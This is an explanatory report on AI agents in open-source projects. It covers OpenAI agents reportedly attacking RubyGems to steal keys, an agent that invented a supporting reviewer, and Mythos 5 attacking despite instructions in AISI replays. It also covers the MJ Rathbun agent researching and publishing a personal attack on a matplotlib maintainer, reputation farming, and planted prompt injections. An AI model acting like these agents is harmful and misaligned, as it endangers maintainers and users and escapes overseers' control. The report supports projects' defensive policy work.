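Agents may also have attacked open-source infrastructure outside a cybersecurity test. On 12 May 2026 Maciej Mensfeld, who works on security for RubyGems, the main registry for Ruby packages, announced a "major malicious attack" involving hundreds of packages. The maintainers suspended new registrations for about four days, according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *Malicious OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign* (2026). The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) later put the total at more than 2,000.

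In September three researchers, Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx, attributed the attack on RubyGems to a group of OpenAI agents. Willison (2026) reviews their evidence in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. Many packages had "oai" in their name, author field or email address, but anyone could fake that. The code looked like the work of a language model, but many companies' models could have written it. Willison is most convinced by a link to another incident, in which agents that OpenAI had confirmed were its own misused some abandoned wikis. The packages fetched similar files to those agents, using similar tricks.

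Many of the packages used RubyDoc.info, a site that automatically builds documentation for Ruby packages, to collect public documents from UK government websites. Willison presumes the agents were working on a research task. Some packages also tried to steal RubyGems users' keys through a flaw that the registry fixed in July. It isn't clear whether they succeeded.

News reports differ on how certain OpenAI's responsibility is. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, writes that researchers had confirmed OpenAI was responsible, while Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*, writes on 15 September that they believed it was and that OpenAI was investigating. OpenAI had already published a notice on the RubyGems incident on 11 September, as part of a series on misalignment in its models, and Järviniemi and colleagues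 cite it among incidents involving those models. OpenAI's link to the attack is therefore probably real, though the details of the campaign rest mainly on the three researchers' work.

Those researchers say OpenAI had not previously told RubyGems that its agents were responsible. If so, the maintainers did not know for four months who had attacked them. Willison points out that either OpenAI couldn't find the attack in its own records or it knew and kept quiet, and he considers both bad.

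Unlike the agents in the myNetwork campaign, the agents at RubyGems did not have to persuade a reviewer, because a registry lets account holders publish packages without approval. Their actions are evidence that agents will misuse open-source services to get a job done, but not that they will deceive a maintainer to do it.

### How much does this apply to ordinary use?

AISI reports no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. Its agents had a task that called for hacking and had spent a long time failing at it. An agent asked to fix a date function has much less reason to look for someone to attack. Järviniemi and colleagues say they have no evidence on how far their results extend beyond cybersecurity challenges. The 60% for Mythos 5 is not the chance that one of its pull requests is malicious.

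The lack of classifiers in AISI's test is a weaker reason for comfort. AISI stresses that models do not reach the public in the configuration it tested. But according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to invited customers for defensive security work without the classifiers built into Fable 5, its generally available counterpart. The test configuration was therefore less unusual for those customers than for most users. Security work on open-source code is also a natural use for such a model.

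Searches of past records have found few comparable cases. After its own incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, for signs of internet access. A first stage flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed, and Anthropic found nothing else as severe as the four incidents it already knew about. This is reassuring about Anthropic's internal use, though an earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four. The search doesn't cover what customers' agents do on GitHub.

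Maintainers also have to consider people who want an agent to attack. The agent at myNetwork wrote a plausible fix, used several identities and argued its case for hours without human help. A criminal with a capable model and no working classifiers could presumably have an agent do the same to many projects at once. Whether the model refuses such requests would then matter more than how it behaves unprompted, and AISI's tests did not measure refusals.

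## What happens when a maintainer turns an agent away?

When criticized, the agent at myNetwork invented a reviewer who agreed with it. Five months earlier, in February 2026, another agent had published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer who had rejected its pull request. Shambaugh describes the case on The Shamblog in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) and three follow-up posts, *More Things Have Happened*, *Forensics and More Fallout* and *The Operator Came Forward*.

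### The matplotlib pull request

Shambaugh volunteers at matplotlib, the Python charting library, which has about 130 million downloads a month. He had noticed that matplotlib could combine arrays of numbers slightly faster by using a different function. He wrote up the problem, measured the gain and left the change as a "good first issue", a label for easy tasks that help newcomers learn how a project works. Shambaugh says this took him longer than making the change himself would have.

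An agent that called itself MJ Rathbun used the account crabby-rathbun to take up the issue. It ran on OpenClaw, the agent program that an intruder put on Cline users' computers later that month. Willison (2026) thought the pull request was clearly AI-generated and noticed that the account's profile had a suspicious row of crustacean emoji, a symbol associated with OpenClaw.

According to a post on the agent's own blog, *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), the first version of its change replaced all 52 uses of the old function, across 20 files, and the project's automated tests failed almost immediately. The old function can combine arrays of different shapes, and the replacement often can't. The agent then cut the change to nine replacements in four files, which passed the tests. It reported that the operation now took 13.18 microseconds instead of 20.63, a 36% reduction.

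Shambaugh closed the pull request on 11 February, writing that the issue was for human contributors. Matplotlib's rules require that a human understand any new code.

The agent logged what it did next in *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). It looked up Shambaugh's past contributions and found that the project had merged his 25% speed improvement. It then wrote a post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". According to Shambaugh, it also searched the web for personal information about him and presented invented details as fact. It linked to the post from the closed pull request. The lessons in its log included "Research is weaponizable", and it planned to document future incidents to build a case for "AI contributor rights".

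The agent later published an apology but left the attack online. It also sent a pull request to SymPy, the algebra library, on 11 or 12 February. Manita and Amari report that contributors there recognised the account about a day later and raised the matter on the project's mailing list.

### Did the agent act alone?

Six days after the attack, the agent's operator came forward anonymously. The operator called the agent a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to open-source scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data. It used models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it was doing.

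By this account, the operator sent the agent only a few messages a day, each five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. When the agent reported the bad reaction, the operator told it to act more professionally.

In his fourth post, Shambaugh gives 75% odds that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction or approval. His strongest evidence is its GitHub activity, which continued at regular intervals for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The agent published the attack eight hours into that stretch. It had also researched and published long posts faster than a person could have by hand, on a blog that existed before the dispute. The agent made no further attacks, which doesn't fit well with the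 idea that its operator was trolling.

This makes it very likely that a program wrote and posted the text. It is weaker evidence that nobody asked for the text, because the operator could have sent one short message at any point in those 59 hours without leaving a trace on GitHub. Nobody outside has seen the operator's messages, and the agent's own statements don't settle the question. In one comment it said both that its operator had given it guidance and that it had deployed itself.

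Shambaugh puts the chance that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20%. The operator is anonymous, had reason to play down their own part, and waited six days before giving a half-hearted apology. They could also have invented the messages and instructions they published. A cryptocurrency named after the agent appeared an hour or two after the story began to spread, which suggests a possible profit motive, though Shambaugh suspects that outsiders created it.

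He gives a 5% chance that a person posed as an agent or had a chatbot write the attack in an ordinary session. He cites a Tsinghua University study estimating that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents. But a person would have found it hard to keep up the schedule at matplotlib.

### The personality file

At the start of each session, OpenClaw agents read a file called SOUL.md that describes who they are and how to behave. The operator published what they said was Rathbun's. The line "Your a scientific programming God!" appears near the top. The file also includes instructions to have strong opinions, support free speech and push back against anyone who tries to "bully or intimidate" the agent, and one of them begins "Don't stand down."

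The file contains nothing about attacking people, and Shambaugh found no sign of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. But the operator had also told the agent to blog often, document its dealings on GitHub and answer comments without asking first, so a blog post about the rejected pull request was part of its job, and the file made a combative one more likely. The only restraint was a vague rule against being an "asshole", which the agent had to interpret for itself. A rule against writing about named people without approval would have been much clearer.

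It isn't certain who wrote the combative lines. OpenClaw's default file includes an invitation for the agent to update it, and the operator said they did not know when "Don't stand down" and the free-speech line had appeared or changed. Spelling mistakes in some lines suggest a human author, while others read like generated text. Shambaugh thinks the operator most likely wrote several lines and the agent added or edited others.

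The file makes the attack easier to understand, but it doesn't prove that particular lines in it caused the attack. Proving that would require running the same model with and without those lines, in something like AISI's replays of the myNetwork attack. This would be difficult because the operator habitually switched models.

Shambaugh argues that the exact degree of autonomy makes little difference to the public, because personal attacks are now easy to produce and hard to trace either way. One reader of his second post objected that this ambiguity helps people who misbehave on purpose, since they can always blame the agent. The reader has a point, and the distinction is essential for researchers studying what models do unprompted. But even if the operator's account is entirely true, they deserve criticism, because they told an agent to answer critics unsupervised, heard about the reaction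 from the agent itself, and kept it running for six more days.

### Should projects judge code on merit alone?

Rathbun mainly argued that a project should judge the code and ignore who wrote it. Many people find this persuasive, with some reason. A change that makes charts appear faster works equally well whoever wrote it, and a rule based on the contributor's identity rewards operators who hide their agents.

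Shambaugh replied on the pull request that speed was only one of matplotlib's goals. The project also had to consider the burden on reviewers, trust, communication and the health of its community. It had reserved this issue to bring in new programmers. He added that the policy would change as AI became more capable and reliable.

After more discussion, the maintainers decided that the speed gain was too fragile and too dependent on the machine to be worthwhile. Shambaugh says they would not have merged the code anyway, but this can't justify the original decision because the finding came later. A reader named John argued that Shambaugh could have avoided the quarrel by rejecting the change on performance grounds at the start. That might have worked, although an agent instructed not to stand down might have disputed that reason too.

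The maintainers' change of mind also shows why "merit" is harder to assess than the agent suggested. Its benchmark showed a gain on one machine, and the tests showed that nothing they covered had broken. Neither could show whether the gain was worth the work of maintaining the change. Someone who knows the project has to decide that, and it takes time.

Projects lack that time. In a 2026 thread on SymPy's mailing list, *AI-assisted SymPy audit*, a reviewer writes that people already open more AI pull requests than the project can handle, and that most pull requests from newcomers "pretty much just get ignored". Suppose a project can review 20 pull requests a week and receives 20 from human newcomers and 180 from agents. If it picks them at random, about two of the newcomers will get a review. Treating every contribution equally, regardless of who sent it, therefore gives most of the reviewers'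 attention to whoever can submit the most.

Maintainers also spend time teaching contributors. A SymPy developer explains in *A policy on generative AI assisted contributions*, a thread on a forum for scientific Python projects, that the usual patient feedback makes little sense when the contributor will probably paste it into a language model and send back the output. The maintainers of Mypy, a tool that checks Python code for errors, are relaxed about AI in general but close mostly AI-generated pull requests from new contributors. They want to develop long-term contributors who understand the code, according to the rule a participant quotes in *Proposal to strengthen SciPy AI policy*.

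An agent can keep lessons too. Rathbun listed some in its post about its failed tests, and OpenClaw agents can reread their saved files in later sessions. But a human newcomer who learns from a small fix may be reviewing other people's work in two years. Matplotlib's maintainers had no reason to expect this from the agent, because they couldn't identify its operator, who might shut it down the next week.

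This argument covers only tasks that a project has set aside for learners. If Rathbun had fixed an ordinary bug, matplotlib would have had to cite scarce review time and the need for someone to answer for the code as its reasons for refusing. A participant on SymPy's mailing list, quoted by Manita and Amari, wrote that with an agent "no human will be held accountable for what it's doing". Shambaugh told the agent that whoever had deployed it was responsible, but at that point nobody at matplotlib knew who that was.

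Few maintainers say they reject code because an AI wrote it. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found explicit distrust of AI-written code in only 1.8% of rejections, while another 12.3% followed a period of inactivity. The largest group of rejections had no recorded reason, so unspoken distrust could be much more common. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) lists maintainers' reasons for labelling a pull request as "slop", a dismissive word for poor generated work. Most reasons concern the change itself or the project's rules, such as a failed build, an incorrect fix or a duplicate. But some maintainers opposed AI on principle or said only that the pull request looked AI-generated.

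The agent's complaint was therefore partly right. Shambaugh did close its pull request without a technical review because it came from an AI agent, and some other maintainers do the same with less explanation. Merit is a good standard for judging code that a reviewer has agreed to examine, but volunteers aren't obliged to examine everything that arrives, and matplotlib had sensible reasons for spending its reviewers' time on people.

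### Why an attack on a reviewer is a security matter

Shambaugh describes himself as the target of an "autonomous influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper". His reasoning is sound, though the wording is too grand for a rude blog post. Anyone who wants to reach matplotlib's users through its official code has to get a change past a few people, and their review protects those users only as long as they feel free to reject a change.

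A public attack makes it harder for a maintainer to say no. He may accept code he doesn't believe is good because he is tired of the argument, or a colleague who watched it may let the next doubtful change through. The xz attacker's sock puppets pressured Lasse Collin in much this way, and Neugebauer (2024) said in a conference talk, *An Obvious Statement About Open Source*, that "maintainer burnout itself was weaponized".

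Agents make this kind of pressure easier to apply. The complaints to Collin went on for months, whereas Rathbun researched its target and published its attack within hours. Contributors do most of their work in public, so an agent can search years of their comments and decisions for something that looks hypocritical. One operator could use agents to target the reviewers of a hundred projects.

Nothing suggests that Rathbun was trying to plant malicious code, and the pull request stayed closed despite its attack. Shambaugh also writes of blackmail, but the agent's conduct was closer to public shaming, because it published straight away instead of threatening to publish unless he gave in.

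Shambaugh estimates, without having counted, that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to its blog. Then the technology news site Ars Technica ran an article with quotations that he had never said or written. His blog blocked AI tools, and he guessed that a chatbot had made up the quotations when it couldn't open the page. Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted that AI had produced the quotations. Within days, false material about him from two AI systems had appeared on the web.

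In his third post, Shambaugh says he was unusually well prepared. He knew at once that the writer was an agent and not an obsessive person who might hurt him, he had already removed his personal details from data brokers, and he had time to write a full reply that day. Many maintainers would have been in a weaker position, and some might reasonably have decided that unpaid work wasn't worth the trouble.

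### Reputation farming

An agent can also try to get its code accepted by earning trust first. Reputation farming means collecting accepted changes, usually small ones, to make an account look trustworthy. Socket, a software security company, has warned that agents able to send large numbers of pull requests could create the conditions for future supply-chain attacks. Nolan Lawson, a Socket developer who maintains the JavaScript database PouchDB, received an email from "Kai Gritun", which introduced itself as an autonomous agent with at least six merged pull requests and offered to work on PouchDB's open issues.

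The agent kai-familiar argues for this kind of standing in its post *The Two-Class Problem of AI Contributors*. (Despite the similar names, it isn't clear whether this is the same agent.) It regards one-off pull requests from anonymous AI contributors as a moderation problem, distinct from the work of persistent agents like itself. It argues that persistent agents have a cryptographic identity (a secret key with which they can sign their work), answer reviews, and return with a fourth pull request after the first three have been merged. It proposes that projects give unidentified pull requests lower priority and more scrutiny, but not reject them automatically.

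A record of an agent's signed changes would help reviewers manage their queue. Their time is better spent on an agent that answers them and has done good work before than on one that sends a change and disappears. But matching signatures show only that the changes were signed with the same key, and the operator could have sold the key or changed the model behind it.

A contributor's useful fixes don't prove good intentions, as the xz attack showed, and agents could produce such fixes in bulk. Suppose an operator runs 100 agents that each send one small correction a week, and projects accept half the corrections. After ten weeks, the operator has 100 accounts with an average of five merged changes each, and volunteers have handled 1,000 pull requests.

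None of this shows that Kai Gritun or kai-familiar had any harmful purpose, and both were open about being agents. It does suggest that a project should use an agent's record mainly to decide what to review first. A project that also grants lighter review, or eventually commit rights, for a good record rewards reputation farming.

### What did the responses achieve?

Closing the pull request kept the code out of matplotlib, as intended, but the agent could continue the argument elsewhere. According to the agent, Shambaugh also hid comments from other bots on the issue. Hiding comments keeps a discussion readable for the newcomers it is meant to help, but the agent cited this as further proof of gatekeeping.

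Matplotlib could have gone further by locking the thread, which stops outsiders from adding to it, or blocking the agent's account, which keeps it out of the project's discussions. Shambaugh wrote that such personal attacks would normally lead to an immediate ban, but that he would hold off to see how an unprecedented situation developed. Neither a lock nor a block would have removed the attack, which was on the agent's own website, or stopped the agent from approaching SymPy.

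Shambaugh's restrained public reply explained the project's reasons to people who had seen only the agent's version. The agent later apologised, but this may have been due more to its operator's instruction to behave more professionally than to anything Shambaugh wrote. His blog posts seem to have limited the damage to his reputation, but they took him many hours.

At SymPy, the mailing-list discussion led to a proposal but no new rule. The project's recently adopted AI policy assumed that a human was behind every contribution. Jassem Manita, who later co-wrote the study with Amari, proposed an amendment on autonomous agents the next day. SymPy closed it unmerged on 9 March, and the issue he had opened about the gap was still unresolved on 7 May.

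Kim Bruning, a reader of Shambaugh's third post, reported that bystanders had retaliated by filling the agent's repositories with prompt injections and a string of characters that makes Claude refuse to continue. Shambaugh had found that chatbots often stopped when he asked them to research the case, and he blamed their safety filters. Bruning thought the planted strings were the more likely cause. If so, they made the incident harder to investigate, while the agent kept submitting code elsewhere.

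Shambaugh finally stopped the agent by finding its operator. He had publicly asked whoever was running it to contact him, anonymously if they liked, and to prove ownership by posting a code from one of the agent's accounts. After the operator came forward, Shambaugh asked them to shut the agent down, and The Shamblog reports that its GitHub account then became inactive. This worked because the operator chose to cooperate, and they never had to give their name. Shambaugh also asked GitHub not to delete the account, so that the public record would survive.

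## May agents join project channels and moderate discussions?

Matplotlib's maintainers could have locked the thread where the agent was arguing with them, but much of a project's everyday conversation happens in chat channels. An agent there can read everything for weeks before anyone notices it, or answer a user's question before a volunteer has finished reading it. Whether a project should allow agents in its channels depends on what they can do there.

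### Four separate powers

An agent in a discussion may be able to read, speak, sort or close reports, and remove posts or people. A project can grant some of these powers without the others.

| Power | What can go wrong | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a channel | People's messages reach a company they never agreed to share them with | No, because nobody can check that every copy is gone |
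| Speaking in it | Users follow bad advice, or volunteers stop answering | Someone can correct the advice, but perhaps not the damage |
| Sorting or closing reports | A real bug disappears from the list that volunteers work from | Easily, if somebody notices |
| Removing posts or people | A person loses access to the community and can't object there | Lifting a ban is quick, but the person may not come back |

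When an agent reads members' messages, the harm is the least visible but the hardest to undo. In spring 2026 Social.coop, a social media server that its members run jointly, suspended a developer whose program passed members' posts, including direct messages, through a language model without letting them opt out. According to Phiffer's *Moderation update from CWG* (2026), the moderators reduced the penalty four weeks later because the program now had an opt-out. Members can now opt out, but they can't take back messages that a model has already processed.

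Old conversations can also mislead. The chat network for the Perl programming language restricts public logs, and its *Standards Of Conduct* explains that readers often copy advice meant for a different problem. An agent that searches logs for answers could make the same mistake many times a day.

The main danger of letting an agent post in a channel is that somebody acts on what it writes. A wrong command for repairing a disk can destroy files, and a later correction won't restore them. An agent that answers everything within seconds also leaves volunteers with little reason to take part. Synchronet, a program for running online bulletin boards, has a language-model chat bot that offers answers unprompted but has to wait between them so that it doesn't dominate a channel.

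TASVideos, a community for computer-assisted video game records, lets people run bots that only log its channel, but allows only two named bots to speak there. This rule was sensible when logging meant saving a text file, but people in the channel can't distinguish a bot that does that from one that sends every line to a language model.

Reopening a report that an agent wrongly closed takes one click, but someone may first have to find it, as at Fedora. An agent may also gain some power to remove posts without being appointed a moderator. For example, if it used an ordinary account on Mozilla's forum for long enough, it could presumably hide newcomers' posts by flagging them.

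### What Libera.Chat allows

Libera.Chat is a volunteer-run network on IRC (Internet Relay Chat), an old text-chat system that many open-source developers still use. The network had about 150,000 registered users and more than a thousand projects at the end of 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

Libera.Chat's first guidelines on language models were fairly relaxed. They allowed the models to read and answer messages, and asked that people be told about it as soon as possible. Anyone running an interactive bot in somebody else's channel needed permission, as did anyone using a channel's conversations to train a model.

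In May 2026 a meeting voted unanimously for much stricter rules, according to the minutes that moonmoon (2026) published as *Monthly General Meeting, May 2026*. Every channel now counts as having opted out of language models unless its operators explicitly allow them. (On IRC, an "operator" is a person who runs a channel. Libera.Chat calls the person who runs a bot its administrator.)

The main rules are:

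- A bot needs permission from the channel's operators before it joins. Its administrator has to ask, and may not use a language model to do so.
- A bot must have a clear label and a traceable administrator, at least one of whom people can reach on the network. It can't be its own administrator or administer other bots.
- Any processing of a channel's messages by a language model counts as public logging and needs permission beforehand. Running the model on one's own computer makes no difference, because nobody else can verify that.
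- The administrator of a language-model bot, or another person who has agreed to do it, must be present in every channel the bot joins.
- Operators who allow language models must announce this in the channel's topic or entry message.

The requirement for a human companion is weaker than it looks, because an administrator could meet it while asleep. It calls only for a connected client, and many IRC users leave theirs connected day and night.

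Under the most important provision, staff assume that a language-model bot may at any moment take any action its software makes available to the model, whatever its prompt contains. If the software includes a command for joining channels, for example, staff disregard an instruction never to use it. This assumption is strict, but AISI's replays, in which Mythos 5 sometimes attacked despite an explicit instruction not to, support it. Staff may also refuse access to agents that somebody could easily misconfigure to break the rules.

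Libera.Chat's policy permits bots that use language models. A simple bot that sends a user's question to a model and posts the reply could qualify, with the operators' permission. In its FAQ, Libera.Chat says the policy is broadly "not compatible with" agents, meaning set-ups in which the model could take actions that no human initiated. Its staff can't be confident that a model able to change its own settings will follow the rules.

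Libera.Chat also restricts the use of its network for communication between bots. EsperNet, another IRC network, prohibits channels that exist mainly for this purpose. These rules seem a useful precaution, since AISI's agents used GitHub to leave accounts and instructions for one another.

People who use a language model for translation have to tell the channel first, and their software must let them switch it off for particular channels and people. This is inconvenient, but they can still take part. The moderators of r/opensource, a Reddit forum, were less accommodating when they banned AI projects in October 2026. According to *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them* (Zorz, 2026), their new rules also shut out solo maintainers and people who don't speak English.

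### The agents that kept arriving

Libera.Chat's *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026) records that, despite the new policy, people were still connecting agents based on OpenClaw and on Hermes, a similar program from the company Nous Research. Several of the agents' administrators had sent emails suggesting that they thought the policy did not cover their software.

Their mistake is understandable. The policy's section on language models begins by permitting them, while the July minutes describe the agents as forbidden "under a combination of policies". To reach that conclusion, an administrator had to combine the ban on joining channels without permission, the assumption that a model may use any available command, and the staff's right to exclude software that is easy to misconfigure.

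The software's own guides probably contributed to the problem. OpenClaw's guide recommends a private server for bots that coordinate with each other, but lists Libera.Chat among the common choices for a public network. Nous Research's *IRC* uses Libera.Chat's address as its example server. Someone following either guide could reasonably have assumed that Libera.Chat accepted such agents.

OpenClaw's default settings require a list of approved channels. This reduces the chance of an agent joining the wrong channel, but it doesn't meet Libera.Chat's standard if the agent or its operator can change the list.

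At the July meeting, someone asked whether the policy should name the offending programs. Attendees decided against it because they believed that agents and their operators tend to assume they are exempt if a list of examples omits them. The worry is reasonable, since such a list would soon be out of date, but the administrators who wrote in might have understood a named example better than a combination of three rules. Attendees chose to clarify the frequently asked questions and return to the policy in January 2027.

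It also reaffirmed that staff should ban agent software that could "wander" between channels, even if a particular agent had not done so. Some careful operators will lose access under this rule, but 38 volunteers can't inspect every agent's configuration, and a safe configuration may later change.

### A label for bots

Libera.Chat has since added a bot mode, which bots can turn on so that other people's software recognises them as bots. A staff member who uses the name She announced it in *New And Upcoming Features*. A bot can't turn the mode on or off while it is in a channel.

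Operators can combine this with a setting that stops labelled bots from joining unless they have an invitation exemption. A labelled bot also can't speak unless an operator gives it "voiced" status, which lets it talk in a restricted channel, or makes it an operator. If a labelled bot is in such a channel, people can therefore be fairly sure that somebody allowed it in.

Voiced status is a better choice for an agent than operator status. Libera.Chat's *Basics of IRC* notes that channels often give helper bots one or the other, but an operator can also silence people and change how the channel works. A project that makes an agent an operator just so it can answer questions may also be giving it the power to ban people.

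The label doesn't show who is responsible for the bot, or whether the bot is a language model or a script that announces new commits. On another network, tilde.chat, every bot has to name its maintainer when someone types a particular command, according to Miles's *Standardising IRC Bot Behavior*. The two measures would work well together.

Both measures depend on cooperation. Libera.Chat strongly recommends bot mode but does not yet require it, and the channel setting has no effect on a bot that presents itself as a person. Members at the July meeting leaned towards making the label compulsory for bots that send generated messages, but they postponed the decision because they could not agree on whether the rule should cover all other bots or how strictly to enforce it.

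### The bcachefs agent in chat

ProofOfConcept, the agent that commits code to bcachefs under its own name, also takes part in the filesystem's main chat channel. The channel is on the OFTC network, so Libera.Chat's rules don't apply. According to bcachefs' *IRC*, a bridge connects the channel to Matrix, another chat system. An agent reading the channel therefore receives messages from people who may never have used OFTC.

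On its website, hosted by bcachefs (2026), the agent describes its first day in chat. When somebody asked whether it was an AI, it said yes, then spent several hours helping people debug their filesystems. This is the agent's own account, and it doesn't include how often the advice worked. Disclosing that it was an AI gave users a chance to decide how far to trust it.

Some of its later answers reached users incomplete. In April, after people had complained, Overstreet (2026) fixed a fault that cut off multi-line messages, such as blocks of code, at the first line break. Incomplete repair instructions can be worse than none, even if the full set was correct, so a project should check what users receive as well as what the model writes.

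The agent also joined arguments about itself. In *IRC Discussion* (2026), a log from 25 February, Overstreet argues that understanding language requires running it as a computation with unrestricted access to the mind or machine doing the understanding. He bases this partly on Rice's theorem, the computer science result that no general method can determine every interesting property of what programs do. He concludes that language models have feelings, and the agent adds arguments in support.

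The user dzwdz objected that a sandbox can allow or block each attempt by a program to open a file or reach a network address. Overstreet told them to educate themselves and swore at them. But dzwdz had a good point, because Rice's theorem limits what anyone can predict about programs in general, while a sandbox only has to control what a program can access. An agent that has no command for banning people and no way to get one can't ban anyone, regardless of what it has understood.

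During the same discussion, the agent claimed that nobody could fix prompt injection without breaking a model's understanding. If that were right, it would be a strong reason not to give the agent power over people whose messages it reads. (It is probably too pessimistic about partial fixes, since newer models resist many more attacks than older ones.)

The discussion took place in the channel where people were also reporting filesystem faults, and the log ends with two such reports. The agent's website now directs visitors to a separate channel for everything except engineering, which should help users who need support avoid such debates.

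Someone then put the log in the agent's public repository, with the participants' chat names and short assessments of what each had contributed. Nothing in the log shows that anyone asked them first. Libera.Chat's *Network policies* require anyone publishing a single conversation to get permission from everyone in it.

There is no good evidence that ProofOfConcept ever had a moderator's powers. In the published log, it argues and looks up old notes but doesn't silence or remove anyone. The log doesn't show who had operator status, however, so the agent may have had it. The agent's published instructions mention chat tools but don't give it a moderator's duties, and Overstreet's description of the April fix covers only sending messages.

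### Bots that can already ban people

Libera.Chat lets some conventional bots remove people. Libera.Chat's *Network bots* describes one, ozone, which disconnects spammers and bans them from the whole network. It can enter a channel by itself if it detects an attack. A channel operator can tell ozone to lift a ban on an innocent user, or can permanently remove it from the channel.

Another bot, litharge, mainly keeps records. After an operator bans somebody, litharge asks for a reason and a duration, and it lifts the ban when the time runs out. Operators can later search for who was banned and why. When a channel takes away someone's operator status, it also has to ask network staff to remove that person's settings from litharge. Any project using a moderation bot should check for a similar weakness.

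No language model with the power to ban people appears in the public records of Libera.Chat or bcachefs, though other communities may have tried one. Measured error rates would matter more than a precedent. Libera.Chat acknowledges that its spam prevention sometimes catches the wrong people but gives no rate.

Even a low error rate can produce many wrongful bans. Suppose 1,000 people speak in a project's channels in a month and ten of them are spammers. If an agent catches nine of the spammers and wrongly bans 1% of everybody else, it bans about 19 people, about ten of them by mistake. More than half of its bans are then wrong, even though the project might describe it as 99% accurate with ordinary users.

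A language model may recognise abuse that a fixed rule would miss, such as an insult without swear words. It may also misread a joke between friends, or punish someone for quoting an abusive message to report it. A troll could use prompt injection to get someone else banned.

### Correcting a wrong ban

Imagine that the library with the date bug has a chat channel and lets an agent ban spammers. A new user asks why the function crashes and pastes thirty lines of error messages, which happen to contain the same web address eight times. The agent bans him. To put this right, the project needs to do the following:

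1. Tell him that he is banned. Otherwise he may see only an error when he tries to send a message. On Libera.Chat the same error can mean that he hasn't registered an account, so he might waste an hour on the wrong problem.
2. Give him the reason, including the message that triggered the ban and the rule it supposedly broke. "Spam" alone doesn't tell him what to dispute. The project should save the original message too, because the agent's explanation may not describe what really caused its decision.
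3. Let him appeal to a person somewhere he can still post. Some Libera.Chat channels have a second channel for appeals, but others keep theirs private.
4. Lift the ban, tell him so, and check whether the agent has banned anyone else for pasting error messages.
5. Record who reversed the ban and why, along with the version of the model and its instructions, so that the project can count its mistakes and see whether a change reduces them.

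Appeals against bans need the most care, because Libera.Chat won't overrule a channel's operators and the operators have no duty to negotiate. A banned user who comes back under another name to ask for help is evading the ban and can be removed from the whole network. A project that leaves an agent in charge overnight should therefore have someone read the appeals in the morning.

A project could also give the agent less power. If the agent can only silence a person for ten minutes and alert the human operators, most spam still stops, and a mistaken timeout expires without an appeal. A user silenced by mistake may still leave annoyed, but he can return and ask his question.

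### Can a code of conduct bind an agent?

Many projects have a code of conduct, a set of rules about how members should treat each other. The Contributor Covenant, which Coraline Ada Ehmke created in 2014 to reduce harassment, is a widely used example. Codes like this are written for members who can remember a warning, regret what they did and want to stay in the community.

An operator can include the code of conduct in an agent's instructions, and the agent will probably follow most of it. Moderators can also enforce the code of conduct by silencing the agent. But a warning does little if the agent starts its next session without a record of it, and an agent may apologise without repairing the harm. The agent in the matplotlib dispute apologised but left its attack online.

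As with careless code, any deterrent has to work on the operator. Under the rules that moonmoon published, Libera.Chat may hold a bot's administrator responsible for what it posts, even if the administrator did not directly cause it, and will hold accountable anyone who refuses to use reasonable safeguards against abuse. Staff may also blame a user who provokes the bot, which seems fair if the user spends an hour getting it to post an insult. Someone unwelcome on the network can't return by running a bot.

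ProofOfConcept raises a different problem because it argues that it is a person. In bcachefs' *Hello* (2026), it says that a system can't understand a passage about grief without modelling what grief does, and that preferences are a basic form of emotion. Even if the first claim is true, a system could model grief without feeling it, and choosing one word over another is weak evidence of an emotion.

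The post also warns that dismissing an AI's claims about its inner life could harm it. Channel operators who accepted this might treat a user who called the agent a bot as abusive. Libera.Chat's rules avoid the problem by requiring a label and a human administrator in every case. Users can be polite to an agent, and moderators can require this, without first agreeing on whether it has feelings.

English Wikipedia has long had a formal procedure for deciding which bots may edit. A bot's operator describes a specific task, other editors comment, and a group of experienced volunteers can allow a limited trial before approving the task. The bot normally edits from its own labelled account, its operator remains responsible, and administrators can block it if it malfunctions.

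Wikipedia's approval process suits a bot with a narrow job better than an agent that can take on new ones, and a project would have to decide whether a new model needs a new approval. Mistakes are also easier to reverse on Wikipedia than in chat, because each page keeps its history. But projects could easily copy the trial. For a month, an agent could send its proposed bans to the human moderators without being able to carry them out, so that they could see how many innocent people it would have removed.

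## What rules have projects made for agents, and who answers for them?

Wikipedia's approval procedure relies on operators asking before they start, but many operators of coding agents don't ask, so open-source projects have begun to publish rules on AI contributions. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, tracked 92 files devoted to AI policy in popular repositories. Projects had created 84 of these files in 2026 and had already revised about half of all 92.

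### The cost of review

*To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) reports that the reason maintainers give most consistently is that AI makes pull requests (PRs) easier to produce but no easier to check. Kyverno, a tool for enforcing an organisation's rules on Kubernetes systems, is a clear example. An article from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) traces Kyverno's AI policy to a chat message that read "20 PRs opened in 15 minutes". Another maintainer replied that just seeing the number was discouraging.

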